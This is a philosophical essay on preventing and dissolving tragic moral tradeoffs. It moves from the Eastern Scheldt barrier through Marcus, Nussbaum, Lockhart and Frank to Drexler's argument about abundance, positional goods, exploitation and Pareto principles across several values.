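The movable barrier across the mouth of the Eastern Scheldt, a tidal estuary in the southwest of the Netherlands, is a standard example of a design that reconciled two values. On 1 February 1953, a storm surge flooded the region and killed 1,835 people. According to the policy researcher Sander Meijerink, the government presented the Delta Plan in 1958, which would close every sea inlet in the region except the Western Scheldt, the shipping route to Antwerp. Dams a few kilometres long would protect the land, so the country would not have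 to strengthen hundreds of kilometres of dikes. Shorter defences would also be easier to inspect and less likely to fail.

The engineers left the Eastern Scheldt until late in the programme because it was the largest inlet and the hardest to close. They planned to dam it in 1978. By the early 1970s, however, people could see the damage from the earlier dams. Without tides, the water quality in parts of the delta had fallen sharply, and many species that depended on the tides or on the mixing of fresh and salt water had disappeared.

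Environmental groups campaigned to keep the Eastern Scheldt open, and oyster and mussel fishers joined them because they feared for their livelihoods. Both groups wanted the government to raise the dikes around the estuary rather than dam it. Most local people and the government's water engineers still wanted the dam. Meijerink says the committee behind the original plan had hardly considered ecology. In the model's terms, the ecological threshold had risen during construction, partly because the work had revealed the damage.

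In 1972, students from Delft and Wageningen proposed a compromise, a barrier that would normally stay open and would close only when a flood threatened. The government later appointed a commission that included biologists and planners as well as hydraulic engineers, and it recommended the same principle. The cabinet agreed on condition that the barrier cost at most 2.1 billion guilders more than a solid dam, which would have cost an estimated 1.5 billion.

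Engineers completed the barrier in 1986, and Doorn recalls Queen Beatrix announcing at the ceremony that "Zeeland is safe." According to *Beyond the Barrier*, a master's thesis at Delft (Buysschaert, 2025), the gates stay open until the forecast water level on the sea side reaches three metres above the Dutch reference for mean sea level. During a storm, operators first close the gates when the sea is one metre higher than the estuary and reopen them once the levels are equal. They close them again at a difference of two metres, then at one metre, and so on. This spreads the load on the dikes inside the estuary and lets some tidal water through during the storm.

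The barrier can satisfy both obligations because safety requires a wall only for a few hours in a bad storm, while the wildlife needs an open estuary the rest of the time. A solid dam would have kept the estuary closed all year for the sake of those few hours. The conflict was contingent because it depended on having to choose between a permanent wall and no wall.

### What the barrier has cost

The barrier cost more than 8 billion guilders, over twice the 3.6 billion that the cabinet's condition allowed. Meijerink adds that maintenance has cost much more than planners expected.

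The ecological damage was smaller than a dam would have caused, but still considerable. Tides normally carry sand in from the sea, and waves wash it off the tidal flats. The barrier hinders the tides, so the flats lose sand to the deeper channels without getting enough back. Buysschaert cites a 2004 estimate that the Delta Works have left the channels of the Eastern Scheldt with a shortage of 400 to 600 million cubic metres of sand. As the flats shrink, birds lose feeding grounds and seals lose places to rest. The loss of sand also weakens the protection of the coast, so the ecological damage eventually becomes a safety problem too. According to Buysschaert, the estuary has not settled into a new balance since 1986.

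Rising seas will make matters worse. Richter (2024), in *Banking on Optimism*, reports that the barrier's design assumed a maximum rise of 40 centimetres by 2100. In 2008 a government commission recommended preparing for up to 1.3 metres by that date, and policymakers settled on 1 metre. Richter accuses Dutch engineers of playing down the threat, but even the older forecasts he criticises them for using ran from 26 to 82 centimetres, with the upper end about twice what the design allowed for.

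Buysschaert gives projections from the national water agency, Rijkswaterstaat, for how often the barrier would have to close if the three-metre rule stays in place:

| Sea-level rise | Closures per year |
|---|---|
| 0.5 metres | About 5 |
| 1.0 metre | Up to 85 |
| 1.5 metres | Up to 418 |

Buysschaert says the barrier now closes about once a year, while Meijerink says once every two years. At 1.5 metres it would close more than once a day on average. Beyond 2.25 metres, the gates could stay shut through several tides in a row, and the barrier would be much like the dam that the environmental groups opposed.

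Each closure cuts the flow of water by about 93 percent, which also reduces the supply of food for mussels. When Buysschaert interviewed 15 people from the affected sectors and the water agency, the shellfish growers were among the least willing to tolerate more closures. They depend heavily on the estuary and have few alternatives. The agency could avoid more closures by letting the water rise higher before it shuts the gates, but then the dikes inside the estuary would have to hold back more water. Safety and ecology would again conflict, over when to close the gates.

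### How much of the conflict ended?

The barrier dissolved much of the tradeoff that the dam would have imposed. It has protected the region for decades without destroying the estuary's ecosystem. Neither the engineers nor the environmental groups expected that much from the other side's preferred plan. Meijerink calls the barrier a success for these reasons but also a compromise, and the two descriptions are in tension. If the ecological threshold was an estuary with healthy tidal flats, the barrier came much closer to meeting it than a dam would have, but still fell short.

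The loss of sand, to which the barrier directly contributes, relocates the harm. It spreads the harm over decades and moves it from people at risk of drowning to birds, seals and, eventually, people who depend on the flats for protection. Whether this harm is comparable to the original one depends on how much weight the estuary deserves. Someone who cares only about human lives would say the barrier solved nearly the whole problem. The cost overrun is harder to classify, because it counts as a tragic loss only if the money would otherwise have met some equally serious need.

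The return of the conflict under higher seas is mostly a different matter, because the barrier does not make the sea rise, and higher dikes would also have come under strain. The barrier dissolved the conflict for as long as the sea stayed near the level it was designed for, and that period is ending. But the Delta Works may have made the next problem harder. Henk Saeijs, the first biologist to work for the water agency, argued that they stopped rivers and tides from depositing sediment, so the land no longer rises with the sea. If he was right, part of the safety people have had since the works began was gained by making the area less safe for those who will live there later.

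The barrier may not have been necessary. Meijerink reports that, with hindsight, many people think it would have been wiser to strengthen the dikes, as the Dutch did along the Western Scheldt. If higher dikes could have met both thresholds, the moral opportunity set was never empty, and the country spent 8 billion guilders to escape a false dilemma. But higher dikes might not have met both, since many engineers at the time thought they would be less safe. Keeping an estuary open doesn't guarantee its health either, as Vitale and colleagues describe ecological degradation in the Western Scheldt too.

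Supporters of the dissolution thesis could reply that engineers will find another joint solution when they need one. The Dutch government's Delta Programme has already concluded that the country could cope with a sea-level rise of as much as five metres, although it would be difficult and expensive. Meijerink describes the four strategies under study:

- Strengthening the existing barriers would keep the sea out, but with one metre of sea-level rise the gates would close dozens of times a year and badly damage the estuary.
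- Damming the whole coast would end the tides in the Eastern Scheldt.
- Building a new dam further out to sea would end them as well.
- Moving with the water would let the land grow again in places, but the country would have to give up parts of Zeeland.

The Dutch are therefore fairly confident that they can keep people safe, but none of these plans would keep both the present tides and all of the land. Co Verdaas, the government's Delta Commissioner, expects that in ten to twenty years the country will have to decide what to do with the barrier.

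## Preventing dilemmas before they arise

The Eastern Scheldt barrier lets its operators protect both the people and the estuary in a storm. Some conflicts have no such solution at the moment of choice. Once the guard orders Sophie to choose between her children, she cannot save both, and no invention could reach her in time. Other people could have spared her the choice only by acting earlier to prevent mothers from being brought before that guard.

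### Consistent rules and a duty to avoid conflict

In her 1980 paper "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency", Ruth Marcus describes a card game in which two players divide a shuffled deck and each reveal their top card on every turn. Black cards beat red cards, and high cards beat low cards. If the ace of hearts meets the two of spades, each player wins under one rule and loses under the other. In a full game of 26 turns, the rules conflict about six times on average.

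The rules are still consistent by Marcus's definition, because the cards could fall in an order that never produces a clash. Similarly, a person who faces a dilemma need not throw out one of her moral rules. Marcus adds the principle that people ought to arrange their lives and institutions so that moral conflicts arise as seldom as possible. This principle is second-order because it concerns the circumstances in which the other rules apply.

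In the card game, a dealer could follow this principle by arranging the deck. The players would have the same moves and rules but would never face a clash. Closing a beach when there is a rip current works similarly. It makes a lone lifeguard less likely to face two people drowning far apart, though it gives her no new way to save them both.

Taken literally, Marcus's principle is too easy to satisfy. The lifeguard could resign, and someone who makes no promises and has no friends or children will face few conflicts of duty. In *Martha Nussbaum*, a television interview with Bill Moyers, Nussbaum says that tragedy happens only to people who are trying to live well. A commander who cared about nobody could have killed Iphigenia calmly. She tells her students to care about things seriously enough that tragedy could happen to them, though not to look for conflict. So the principle needs a limit.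 People should reduce the clashes between their commitments without giving up the commitments, for example by hiring a second lifeguard.

### What Nussbaum takes from Hegel

To prevent the next tragic choice, people first have to notice that they have just faced one. Nussbaum's tragic question, whether any option is free from serious wrongdoing, helps them notice. Cost-benefit analysis, which compares the total gains and losses of each option, helps only with the obvious question of what to do. Nussbaum argues that it often hides a tragic situation because it suggests there is nothing else to ask. Suppose an analyst shows that the lifeguard was right to swim left. The town might then consider the matter settled. Someone who asks the tragic question will see that every option left a person to drown, and may ask why there was only one lifeguard.

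Nussbaum takes this forward-looking step from the German philosopher Hegel's reading of Sophocles's play *Antigone*. Antigone's brother has died as a traitor to his city, and Creon, its ruler, forbids anyone to bury him, on penalty of death. Antigone believes she has a religious duty to bury him. Khatab (2017), in *Ethical Consciousness in the Spirit of Tragedy*, discusses Hegel's account of the play as a conflict between divine and human law.

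Perry Link, a reader of the *New York Review of Books*, asked Nussbaum how to judge actions that help one species and hurt another. She replied that when every option is wrong, people should do the least harm they can and accept a guilt that even reparations cannot completely remove. Then they should try to bring about a world in which nobody has to make such a choice. She was drawing on Hegel, whose example, by her account, was that the modern liberal state has largely removed Antigone's dilemma because its laws protect people carrying out important religious duties.

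*Antigone's Choice* recounts that Nussbaum had earlier noted a drawback of Hegel's theory in *The Fragility of Goodness* (1986). She wrote that his idea of reconciling the opposed forces would make tragedy a "primitive or benighted stage of ethical life and thought". Her later position keeps the hope of reform but doesn't treat the original conflict as a misunderstanding. A better law would help the next person in Antigone's position, but Antigone's death would be no less of a loss.

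The law would remove the order that Antigone has to disobey and the penalty for disobeying it, but it would give her no new power, since she was always able to bury her brother. Whether that dissolves the conflict depends on what the order was for. If Creon's city can deter traitors by other means, it can let families bury their dead and lose nothing serious. But if leaving traitors unburied were the only way to protect the city, the new law would resolve the conflict in Antigone's favour and leave the city's claim unmet.

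Religious freedom also leads to harder cases. Suppose a couple's religion forbids blood transfusions and their child will die without one. Requiring the transfusion would put the parents in something like Antigone's position, but protecting their religious duty would endanger the child. A liberal state's legislature and courts have to decide how far that protection reaches, so part of the conflict has moved to them. Such cases are far rarer than funerals, so the protection is still a large gain.

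A person can also accept a choice as tragic too quickly. In *Justice for Animals*, Nussbaum argues that some people need animal products for their health, although producing them usually wrongs the animals. She eats fish and dairy, and regards both as unjust in their present form. Milburn (2025), in *Let Them Eat Hake?*, replies that people with these needs already have better options, such as plant-based meat or animals that probably cannot feel, like oysters, and that governments could redirect farm subsidies to lower the prices of these foods. If he is right, part of this conflict is a false dilemma.

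Nussbaum's larger plan is for constitutions to guarantee every citizen a threshold level of certain capabilities, meaning opportunities such as being able to have good health or take part in politics. Stein (2009), in *Nussbaum*, objects that however much society spends on them, some people will never reach the threshold, though more spending may still help them a little. If their claims have absolute priority, society may never stop spending on them and turn to people above the threshold. Stein adds that Nussbaum has no principle for choosing between two people below the threshold.

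She says the thresholds should not be utopian. But a legislature that lowers a threshold only because some citizens cannot reach it leaves them no better off, and one that keeps it promises something no institution can deliver. Good institutions can prevent many tragic choices, but only where they can meet the claims involved.

### Lockhart's standard for whole courses of action

Critics sometimes object to a new technology because it will raise difficult moral questions. Lockhart (1996), in *Technological Fixes for Moral Dilemmas*, replies that if this counts against a technology, then sparing people difficult moral decisions must count in favour of one. He uses "dilemma" loosely, for any decision in which every option is seriously objectionable, so his argument applies to tragic tradeoffs in general, whether or not the agent can avoid doing wrong.

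Lockhart's examples are mostly medical. Before general anaesthesia, surgeons had to decide whether an operation would do enough good to justify the agony. The polio vaccine spared doctors from deciding whether to put patients into iron lungs, breathing machines they might never leave. Lockhart concedes in a note that most patients did not stay in them permanently. He also credits the miner's safety lamp with preventing explosions, so that people less often had to decide when to give up on trapped miners. Historians dispute how many lives the lamp saved, because mine owners also used it to work gassy seams that had been too dangerous before.

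Anaesthesia gives the surgeon a new option at the moment of choice, so it is more like the baby monitor than a closed beach. The vaccine is a clearer case of prevention. It reduces the number of people who become unable to breathe, though it does nothing for a patient who already is.

Lockhart expects critics to reply that technology created all these dilemmas. Genetic screening, for instance, can warn couples who carry a serious disease before they conceive, which spares them a decision about abortion. But they would not have faced that decision if nobody had invented prenatal diagnosis. Lockhart answers that even if the charge were true, a technology could still bring enough benefits to be worth its dilemmas. He also doubts that people could avoid all dilemmas by giving up technology, or that they should if they could.

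This is a reasonable answer, and the charge doesn't fit all of his examples. Surgery did not create the problem of dislocated hips, for instance. Even when the charge is fair, a later invention may leave people better off than they were before the earlier one. Some car crashes leave families deciding whether to end life support. Air bags prevent some of those decisions while letting people keep the benefits of cars.

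The philosophical part of Lockhart's case begins with the fact that present choices affect which decisions a person will face later. A woman who becomes a surgeon will have to make different moral decisions from those she would have made as a librarian. Lockhart asks the reader to imagine choosing a whole lifetime's actions at once. He argues as follows:

1. Some courses of action are morally better than others. On a view based on moral rules, the better course contains a higher proportion of right acts. On a consequentialist view, it produces more expected utility. A mixed view gives weight to both.
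2. The best course open to a person might begin with a wrong act.
3. If so, the standard for courses and the standard for individual acts conflict, and the standard for courses should win. Suppose act *x* is right but 10,000 wrong acts would follow it, while act *y* is wrong but 10,000 right acts would follow it. Lockhart thinks it makes more sense to choose *y*.
4. People are more likely to act wrongly in moral dilemmas, because it is harder to know what is right or to do it.
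5. So people should generally try to stay out of dilemmas, and sometimes a wrong act is justified because it prevents them.

The second step looks impossible if "ought" implies "can". If a person can always do the right thing, then some course open to her contains no wrong acts, and that course must be the best. Lockhart agrees that such a course exists but says that nobody will follow it, because people sometimes freely choose to do wrong and often make mistakes about what is right. Suppose someone acts wrongly in one dilemma out of five. If one wrong act now would spare her ten later dilemmas, she can expect to avoid two wrong acts by committing one.

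### Can preventing dilemmas justify a wrong act?

Lockhart's conclusion depends on letting people treat their own future failings as fixed. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's example of Professor Procrastinate shows why this is controversial. The professor is the best person to review a book and could finish on time, but he knows that if he accepts, he will never write the review. Some philosophers think he should decline because he wouldn't write it. Others think he should accept and write it, since nothing is stopping him. Lockhart has to side with the first group. His conclusion is more troubling than theirs, though, because declining to write a review wrongs nobody.

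The arithmetic also treats all wrong acts as equal, so that a lie and a killing each count as one. Even when the acts are of the same kind, many people think a moral rule limits what they may do now, rather than setting a target to reach over a lifetime. If a doctor betrayed one patient's confidence today because she knew it would stop her from betraying two others next year, today's patient could still complain that she had betrayed him.

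Lockhart's main example is an imaginary disease that kills people slowly and in terrible pain. Patients beg their doctors to hasten their deaths, and doctors and families must decide whether to agree. A vaccine exists, but it causes severe temporary discomfort, and too few people volunteer for it. Lockhart argues that the government might be justified in making vaccination compulsory, even if this wrongly infringed liberty, because it would prevent so many dilemmas.

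Compulsory vaccination seems defensible here, but probably because it prevents so many painful deaths. If the disease killed people in their sleep, so that no doctor ever had to decide anything, the case for the vaccine would still be strong. Now suppose the government left the disease alone and had a computer automatically refuse all requests to die. Doctors and families would no longer have a decision to make, but the patients would suffer just as much. The number of difficult decisions is a poor measure of what matters most, which is whether people's serious claims go unmet.

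The example also departs from Lockhart's theory, which is about one person's course of action. Here the government commits the wrong, doctors and families avoid the dilemmas, and citizens who did not want the vaccine bear the discomfort. None of them is trading an earlier act of their own for a later one. If the benefits are large enough, compulsion may not be wrong. If it is still wrong, the government has prevented many tragic choices by making one itself, and the people it forced have a claim against it. It may owe them an apology or compensation.

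Greater knowledge would also weaken Lockhart's argument. His fourth step is mostly about what Sayre-McCord calls epistemic dilemmas, where the agent does not know which act is right. An agent who always knew and did what was right would commit no wrong acts in these dilemmas, so an early wrong act would have no later ones to prevent. She might still want to avoid such choices because of the losses they involve. Marcus's principle would still apply fully to her, because in a genuine dilemma even a perfect judge leaves an obligation unmet.

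### Would longer lives mean fewer tragic choices?

Lockhart applies his standard to technology that would slow or reverse ageing. Families now have to decide whether to continue expensive treatment that is unlikely to work and whether to put a parent in a nursing home, and more will face these decisions as populations age. He thinks an age limit on some treatments would not settle the matter, because people would still have misgivings about denying a heart transplant to a 66-year-old who had just begun to enjoy her retirement. He concludes that longer lives would probably mean fewer of these choices, and that this benefit would outweigh any short-term wrong in developing the technology.

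In a town with a steady population of one million where everyone lives to 80, 12,500 people die each year. If everyone lived to 160 and the population stayed the same, 6,250 would die each year, and families would face about half as many decisions about dying relatives annually. Over a lifetime, however, each person would still have two parents who grew old and died.

The population would stay the same only if people also had half as many children per year. If births continued at 12,500 a year, the town would eventually have two million inhabitants, and 12,500 of them would again die each year. Lockhart mentions critics who fear strict limits on having children but does not find their arguments convincing. If a government had to enforce such limits, the conflict would move from care of the old to the freedom to start a family.

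His better argument is that each death might be less tragic. Someone who has had time to reach her main goals may find it easier to accept death, and so may her family. That is plausible for some people, though others would use the extra decades to form new attachments and goals. It also matters whether the treatment shortens the period of frailty before death, because five years of dementia would leave a family with much the same decisions at 155 as at 75.

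### Dilemmas people create for themselves

Some conflicts exist only because the agent has already done something wrong, as when a man makes two promises that he knows he cannot keep together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these self-imposed dilemmas and contrasts them with dilemmas that the world or other people impose, such as Sophie's. They are the easiest to prevent, since the agent only had to behave properly earlier on. (The biblical Jephthah, whose rash vow cost his daughter her life, is an old example.)

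Opponents of moral dilemmas disagree about self-imposed ones. Alan Donagan accepted that these are possible but did not think they revealed a flaw in moral theory, because a theory tells people how to behave, and if they ignore it, they may end up in situations where no option is right. Others side with Hill, because people do wrong so often that a theory with no advice for them afterwards would be of little use. The man who made two conflicting promises still has to decide which to break and how to make amends.

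Many conflicts fit neither group neatly. Nussbaum told Moyers about having a meeting at the same time as her child's school play. The clash arose because she had chosen to have both a career and a child, but neither choice was wrong. Moyers suggested that people learn to rank their obligations. Nussbaum answered that a good person does not stop caring about her daughter on a day when work comes first. Better institutions could prevent many such conflicts, for example if employers let parents move their meetings.

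Whether an agent is responsible for a dilemma depends partly on how much she could foresee. A lifeguard who could not have predicted a rip current is not responsible for the dilemma it creates, but she is partly responsible if she had a reliable forecast and opened the beach anyway. As people's foresight improves, fewer of the dilemmas they face will be bad luck. An agent who could foresee everything would face only dilemmas she had allowed or could not have prevented. But allowing a dilemma is not always wrong, because prevention has drawbacks too. For example, closing the beach every day would prevent drownings but also stop everyone from swimming there.

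Preparations can also cause harm. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments used tracking apps and other surveillance to try to control infections without further lockdowns. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* warns that authorities may keep such tools after the emergency, even when the law sets an end date, and may use the data for other purposes. A country that keeps these tools in case of another pandemic may permanently reduce privacy to avoid a rare conflict between health and freedom.

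### Does removing moral struggle remove something valuable?

If institutions prevented most tragic choices, people would also experience less moral struggle, which includes temptation, doubt about what is right, and guilt afterwards. In *What Do We Have to Lose?*, the philosopher Lily Frank imagines a "moral Shangri-La" where technology makes good behaviour almost effortless. A drug keeps people sympathetic to victims of distant disasters, street lighting calms potential fights, and robot diplomats negotiate peace. Frank asks whether moral progress would end there.

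Struggle may help people improve, since people who never struggled might become complacent and stop questioning their customs. But distress is an unreliable way to produce reform. Nurses often suffer moral distress when lack of time or hospital policy stops them from doing what they think is right. Some become whistleblowers, but distress also leaves some numb to ethical problems or makes them consider leaving their jobs.

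Frank concludes that progress does not depend on struggle. If technology handled routine matters, a doctor would have more attention left for difficult ones, such as whether a patient with mild dementia is able to refuse life-saving treatment. People can also make progress by extending principles they already accept. Frank gives the example of growing recognition of gay rights in the United States, which gradually led to more acceptance of transgender people.

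Frank leaves open whether struggle has some other value. An Aristotelian might object that virtuous people know what they are doing and choose it for its own sake, which someone influenced by a drug or a pleasant smell may not do. A Kantian might add that an act has moral worth only if the agent does it out of duty. Frank suggests that people could use these technologies as training, or adopt them out of respect for duty.

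Both objections are much weaker against preventing dilemmas than against changing people's motives. If an employer moves a meeting so that a mother can go to the school play, she still decides to go and knows why. The only difference is that she no longer has to neglect something else that matters.

Nussbaum says that much of the value of moral life lies in the struggle with difficult circumstances, though she warns against romanticising that struggle. But even if tragic choices make people wiser, the harm usually falls on someone else. If a man drowned because a town had only one lifeguard, the town could not decently tell his family that it hired only one so that hard choices would improve her character.

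A more practical worry is that people will lose the ability to handle tragic choices well. A lifeguard who has always worked with a colleague may freeze on the day the colleague is ill and two swimmers need help. The town can prepare her with drills in which she has to choose quickly between two dummies in the water.

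## Abundance and improvements that leave no one worse off

A town that hires only one lifeguard usually does so because it cannot afford two. Many tragic choices have the same cause, since a richer town or hospital could meet claims that a poorer one has to choose between. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that if the supply of resources grew a thousandfold, people would have much less reason to fight over them, because a fair share would give each side most of what it could hope to gain.

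Drexler (2018), in the talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, describes a "Paretotopian" future. The word combines "utopian" with "Pareto improvement", a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off, measured from a stated starting point. Drexler expects the new resources to come from AI systems that automate production and research. He thinks the world could then end poverty while the richest people kept their position. He imagines billionaires building starships and the poorest people having orbital spacecraft.

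A 2024 article by Drexler, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, describes these futures a little more loosely, as ones in which almost everyone is better off and almost no one is worse off. This definition allows a few people to end up worse off, and their losses could be grave.

### A fair share of a larger total

In Drexler's model, two parties divide a quantity of resources. If the total is fixed at 1, whatever one party gains the other loses. He assumes that a party's utility, the benefit it gets from its resources, rises with the logarithm of those resources. Each doubling then adds the same utility, whether a person goes from $100,000 to $200,000 or from $100 million to $200 million.

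Drexler presents the model in diagrams, but a numerical example can also illustrate it. Suppose each party starts with 0.5, and a party that ends up with *q* gains ln(*q* / 0.5) in utility. The table shows what happens if the total grows by half, to 1.5, and if it grows to 1,000.

| New total | Share | Amount | Gain in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| 1.5 | 90% | 1.35 | 0.99 |
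| 1.5 | 10% | 0.15 | −1.20 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 6.91 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 7.50 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 5.30 |

In the small expansion, a party that takes 90% gains more than twice as much utility as it would from an equal split, and it leaves the other party poorer than before. In the large expansion, half the total brings about 92% of the gain that the larger share would bring. Even the party left with 10% has 200 times what it started with. (It comes out ahead as soon as the total passes 5.)

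However, the larger share is worth exactly as much extra utility as before. For any total *Q*,

ln(0.9*Q*) − ln(0.5*Q*) = ln 1.8 ≈ 0.59.

The advantage of taking more has not shrunk at all. It only looks small next to the gain that both shares bring.

In a footnote to his 2024 article, Drexler imagines someone who receives $100,000 a year and compares the gain from doubling that income with the gain from receiving $200 million instead of $100 million. The logarithmic model treats the two gains as equal, but most people would care far more about the first. Drexler concludes that the value people place on an outcome depends on where they stand when they consider it. If he is right, a party looking ahead from 0.5 would see less than 0.59 of extra value in the larger share. That helps his argument, but it also makes the argument depend on a claim about human psychology that the logarithmic model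 does not capture.

It also means timing matters. Drexler says the parties must in effect make a single decision about the whole expansion before it happens. At 3.5% a year, which he gives as the typical rate of world economic growth, the total would take about 12 years to grow by half and about 200 years to grow a thousandfold. A thousandfold expansion is roughly 17 successive expansions of 50%, so parties who bargained over each one separately would face the temptations of the small expansion 17 times.

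### How much risk is a larger share worth?

Drexler also expects restraint because "greed brings risk". A party that tries to take nearly everything will meet resistance and may lose. He gives no figures, so the following calculation is an illustration and not his.

Suppose a party can accept half of the new total or try to grab 90%. The attempt fails with probability *p*, and failure returns the party to its original 0.5, for a gain of zero. If it cares only about its expected utility, it should try only when

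(1 − *p*) × ln(1.8*Q*) > ln *Q*,

which is the same as

*p* < ln 1.8 / ln(1.8*Q*).

As the total rises from 1.5 to 1,000, the risk of failure below which the grab is worth trying falls from about 59% to about 8%. The advantage of the larger share stays at 0.59, but the party's loss from a failed attempt rises from 0.41 to 6.91.

The result depends heavily on what happens to the loser. Suppose a failed grab leaves the grabber with 10% and the other side with 90%. The highest risk of failure worth taking is then ln 1.8 / ln 9, or about 27%, whether the total is 1.5 or a million. So abundance discourages a fight when the fight could destroy it, as a war might. Drexler mentions global destruction as one possible consequence of conflict. But if both sides are sure that the loser will still live in comfort, growth gives them no extra reason to share.

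The calculation is also based only on self-interest, so it can't show that grabbing is wrong. A party with a 95% chance of success would do better by grabbing, even in the large expansion.

In *My Critique Of Drexler*, a response to Drexler's book *Radical Abundance*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that wealth would calm people down. He writes that most economists long ago gave up the idea that people will be satisfied once they have "enough". He argues that people and nations with less energy, fewer raw materials or worse designs would still be poor by comparison, and would struggle to escape that position. Drexler replied that he had been writing about the vital interests of nations, not about what would satisfy individuals. The logarithmic model doesn't depend on anyone being satisfied either, since utility in it never stops rising. Hanson's point about comparison is harder to answer,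 because the model leaves out any good whose value depends on what other people have.

### Goods that growth cannot multiply

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) without clearly defining it. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, interprets the term as meaning scarce goods whose supply, at least in the short or medium term, can be increased little or not at all without a loss of quality. The limit can be physical, as with paintings by the Old Masters, or social. A status symbol is worth less once everyone owns one, and a beach is no longer undiscovered once enough tourists find it.

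Hirsch used the idea to explain why growth had disappointed people. As economies grew and most people could meet their basic needs, they began to want things that growth could not supply to everyone, such as land for leisure and leadership jobs. People had cared less about who got how much while growth was making everyone better off, but now conflict over distribution returned.

The same thing can happen in Drexler's model. Suppose both parties want the only house by the sea. A party with 90% of the resources can bid up to 1.35 for it when the total is 1.5, and up to 900 when the total is 1,000. The other party can bid at most a ninth as much in each case, so the richer party wins the auction even after a thousandfold expansion. Each positional good therefore gives both parties a reason to want the larger share, however rich they become.

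Competition for such goods can also waste much of what growth provides. In one of Hirsch's examples, more people compete for the same number of leadership jobs, so employers can demand more education, and applicants spend years qualifying for jobs that once required less. Hirsch called this kind of competition zero-sum, but Tyssedal notes that this is only roughly true. A suburb can usually take a few more houses without being spoiled, so one family's gain need not be another's loss.

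Greater capability can loosen some of these limits. People can build another road when one is congested, or turn farmland back into wilderness. A fixed supply also matters little if there is a good substitute. But the top places in any ranking are, as the economist Robert Frank puts it, "fixed inescapably by the laws of simple arithmetic". Even unlimited power could not let two people both be the richest person in the world, so two people who each want to be first have a necessary conflict.

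Losing a seaside house is disappointing but not tragic, since nobody has a serious moral claim to be richer than everyone else. The stakes are higher for some of the goods that the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift call positional, meaning goods whose value to a person depends on her place in their distribution. Legal representation is one of their examples. If two parents are fighting over custody of a child and both become able to afford far better lawyers, neither gains an advantage, and one may still lose the child. *Priority and Position* quotes Brighouse and Swift's conclusion that growth cannot be relied on to improve the position of the worse off in such goods.

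Power over other people is the most serious case. In his 2024 article, Drexler allows that vast wealth would only partly ease the competition for status and that the desire for power over others "remains problematic". He hopes that good enough defences would keep everyone safe from richer neighbours, though he says the idea needs more work. This is more promising than trying to satisfy everyone who wants to dominate, because two people can both be free from being ruled but cannot each rule the other. If only the claim to be free from rule is serious, a world with strong defences could meet everyone's serious claims while still frustrating anyone who wanted to be a tyrant. Without such defences, someone who went from 0.5 to 100 could end up richer but less free because her neighbour had 900.

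### Better off than before, but still wronged

A Pareto improvement, which helps some people and harms nobody, can still leave an agent with a tragic tradeoff she did not have before. This is possible because a Pareto improvement is defined relative to a starting point, whereas a tragic tradeoff depends on the options an agent has now. Suppose two swimmers get into trouble at a beach with no lifeguard, and both drown. If the town had hired a lifeguard who could reach only one of them, one swimmer would have lived and the other would have been no worse off. Hiring her would have been a Pareto improvement, but it would also have created a tragic choice, because without her nobody could have saved either swimmer.

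The starting point may also be unjust. Suppose the two parties had 0.5 each until one of them seized most of the other's land, leaving 0.9 and 0.1. The total then grows to 1,000 and the shares stay the same, so the thief has 900 and the victim has 100. Both are a thousand times richer than just after the theft, and the victim is 200 times richer than before it. But if nobody had taken her land and the shares had stayed equal, she would have had 500, so she can welcome the growth and still demand what she is owed.

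Philosophers who write about exploitation make a similar distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), harmful exploitation leaves the victim worse off than she was and than she was entitled to be. In mutually beneficial exploitation, both parties gain, but one takes unfair advantage of the other. John Locke gave an early example in which a seller charges the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sells for £100, just because the captain has to pay it. The captain gains, since he would rather buy the anchor than lose his ship, but Locke thought the seller had wronged him.

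Most philosophers think such deals are wrong because they are unfair, although Ferguson, in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, argues that this view cannot be sustained. It is also unclear how bad the deals can be, since a seller who sails past without offering the captain an anchor leaves him worse off than one who overcharges him. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* discusses the idea that a deal both sides agree to and benefit from cannot be morally worse than no deal. But even someone who accepts this claim can say that the captain deserved a third option, an anchor at the usual price.

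Abundance makes that third option much easier to provide. In the example of the stolen land, the thief could hand over 400 of his 900, lose very little utility, and still have more than 500 times what he held before the expansion. When everyone was poor, returning the land might have left his own children hungry, which could have made the choice a tragic tradeoff. Once he is rich, he no longer has that excuse, though he still has to choose to act justly.

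Some wrongs remain even when the victim gets a fair share. Suppose a government wants to flood a valley for a reservoir. It moves every family by force to a better house in a better town, and a few years later they all agree that their lives have improved. They can still complain that the government had no right to move them. A richer government could offer enough money to persuade most families to leave, which would respect their rights as well as improve their lives. But one family might refuse any price because their parents are buried in the valley. If people downstream need the reservoir to survive a drought, the government has to override the family's refusal or leave those people in danger, however large its budget. It could avoid this choice only by finding another source of water.

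### Pareto principles for more than one value

The families in the valley gained in comfort but lost control over where they lived. One response is to apply the idea of a Pareto improvement to values as well as people. Hedden and Muñoz (2023), in *Dimensions of value*, defend two principles of this kind:

- *Weak Pareto*: if A is better than B along every dimension of value, then A is better overall.
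- *Strong Pareto*: A is also better overall if it beats B on just one dimension, provided that it is at least equally good on every other.

The philosopher Ruth Chang has offered counterexamples to these principles, though they may seem too obvious to need defending. In one, a life scores 50 for pleasure and 50 for meaning, and another scores 100 for pleasure and 50 for meaning. Strong Pareto implies that the second life is better, but Chang thinks it could be worse, because too much pleasure may make a life unbalanced. Hedden and Muñoz reply that if balance matters in itself, it should count as a third dimension. They suggest scoring it as −2 times the gap between the other two scores. The first life then scores (50, 50, 0) and the second scores (100, 50, −100), so Strong Pareto does not apply, because the second life is worse in balance.

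They treat courage similarly. Someone can be too willing to take risks, but that only shows that the relevant dimension is how close her willingness is to the right amount. They define a dimension as a genuine and distinct respect in which things can be good or bad, and which affects overall value.

A critic could say that this makes the principles impossible to refute, since a defender can always add another dimension. There is some truth in that, but it is also useful to make anyone who claims that a change involves no sacrifice list everything that matters and check each item. By that test, forcing the families out of the valley was not a Pareto improvement, because it left them with less control over their own lives.

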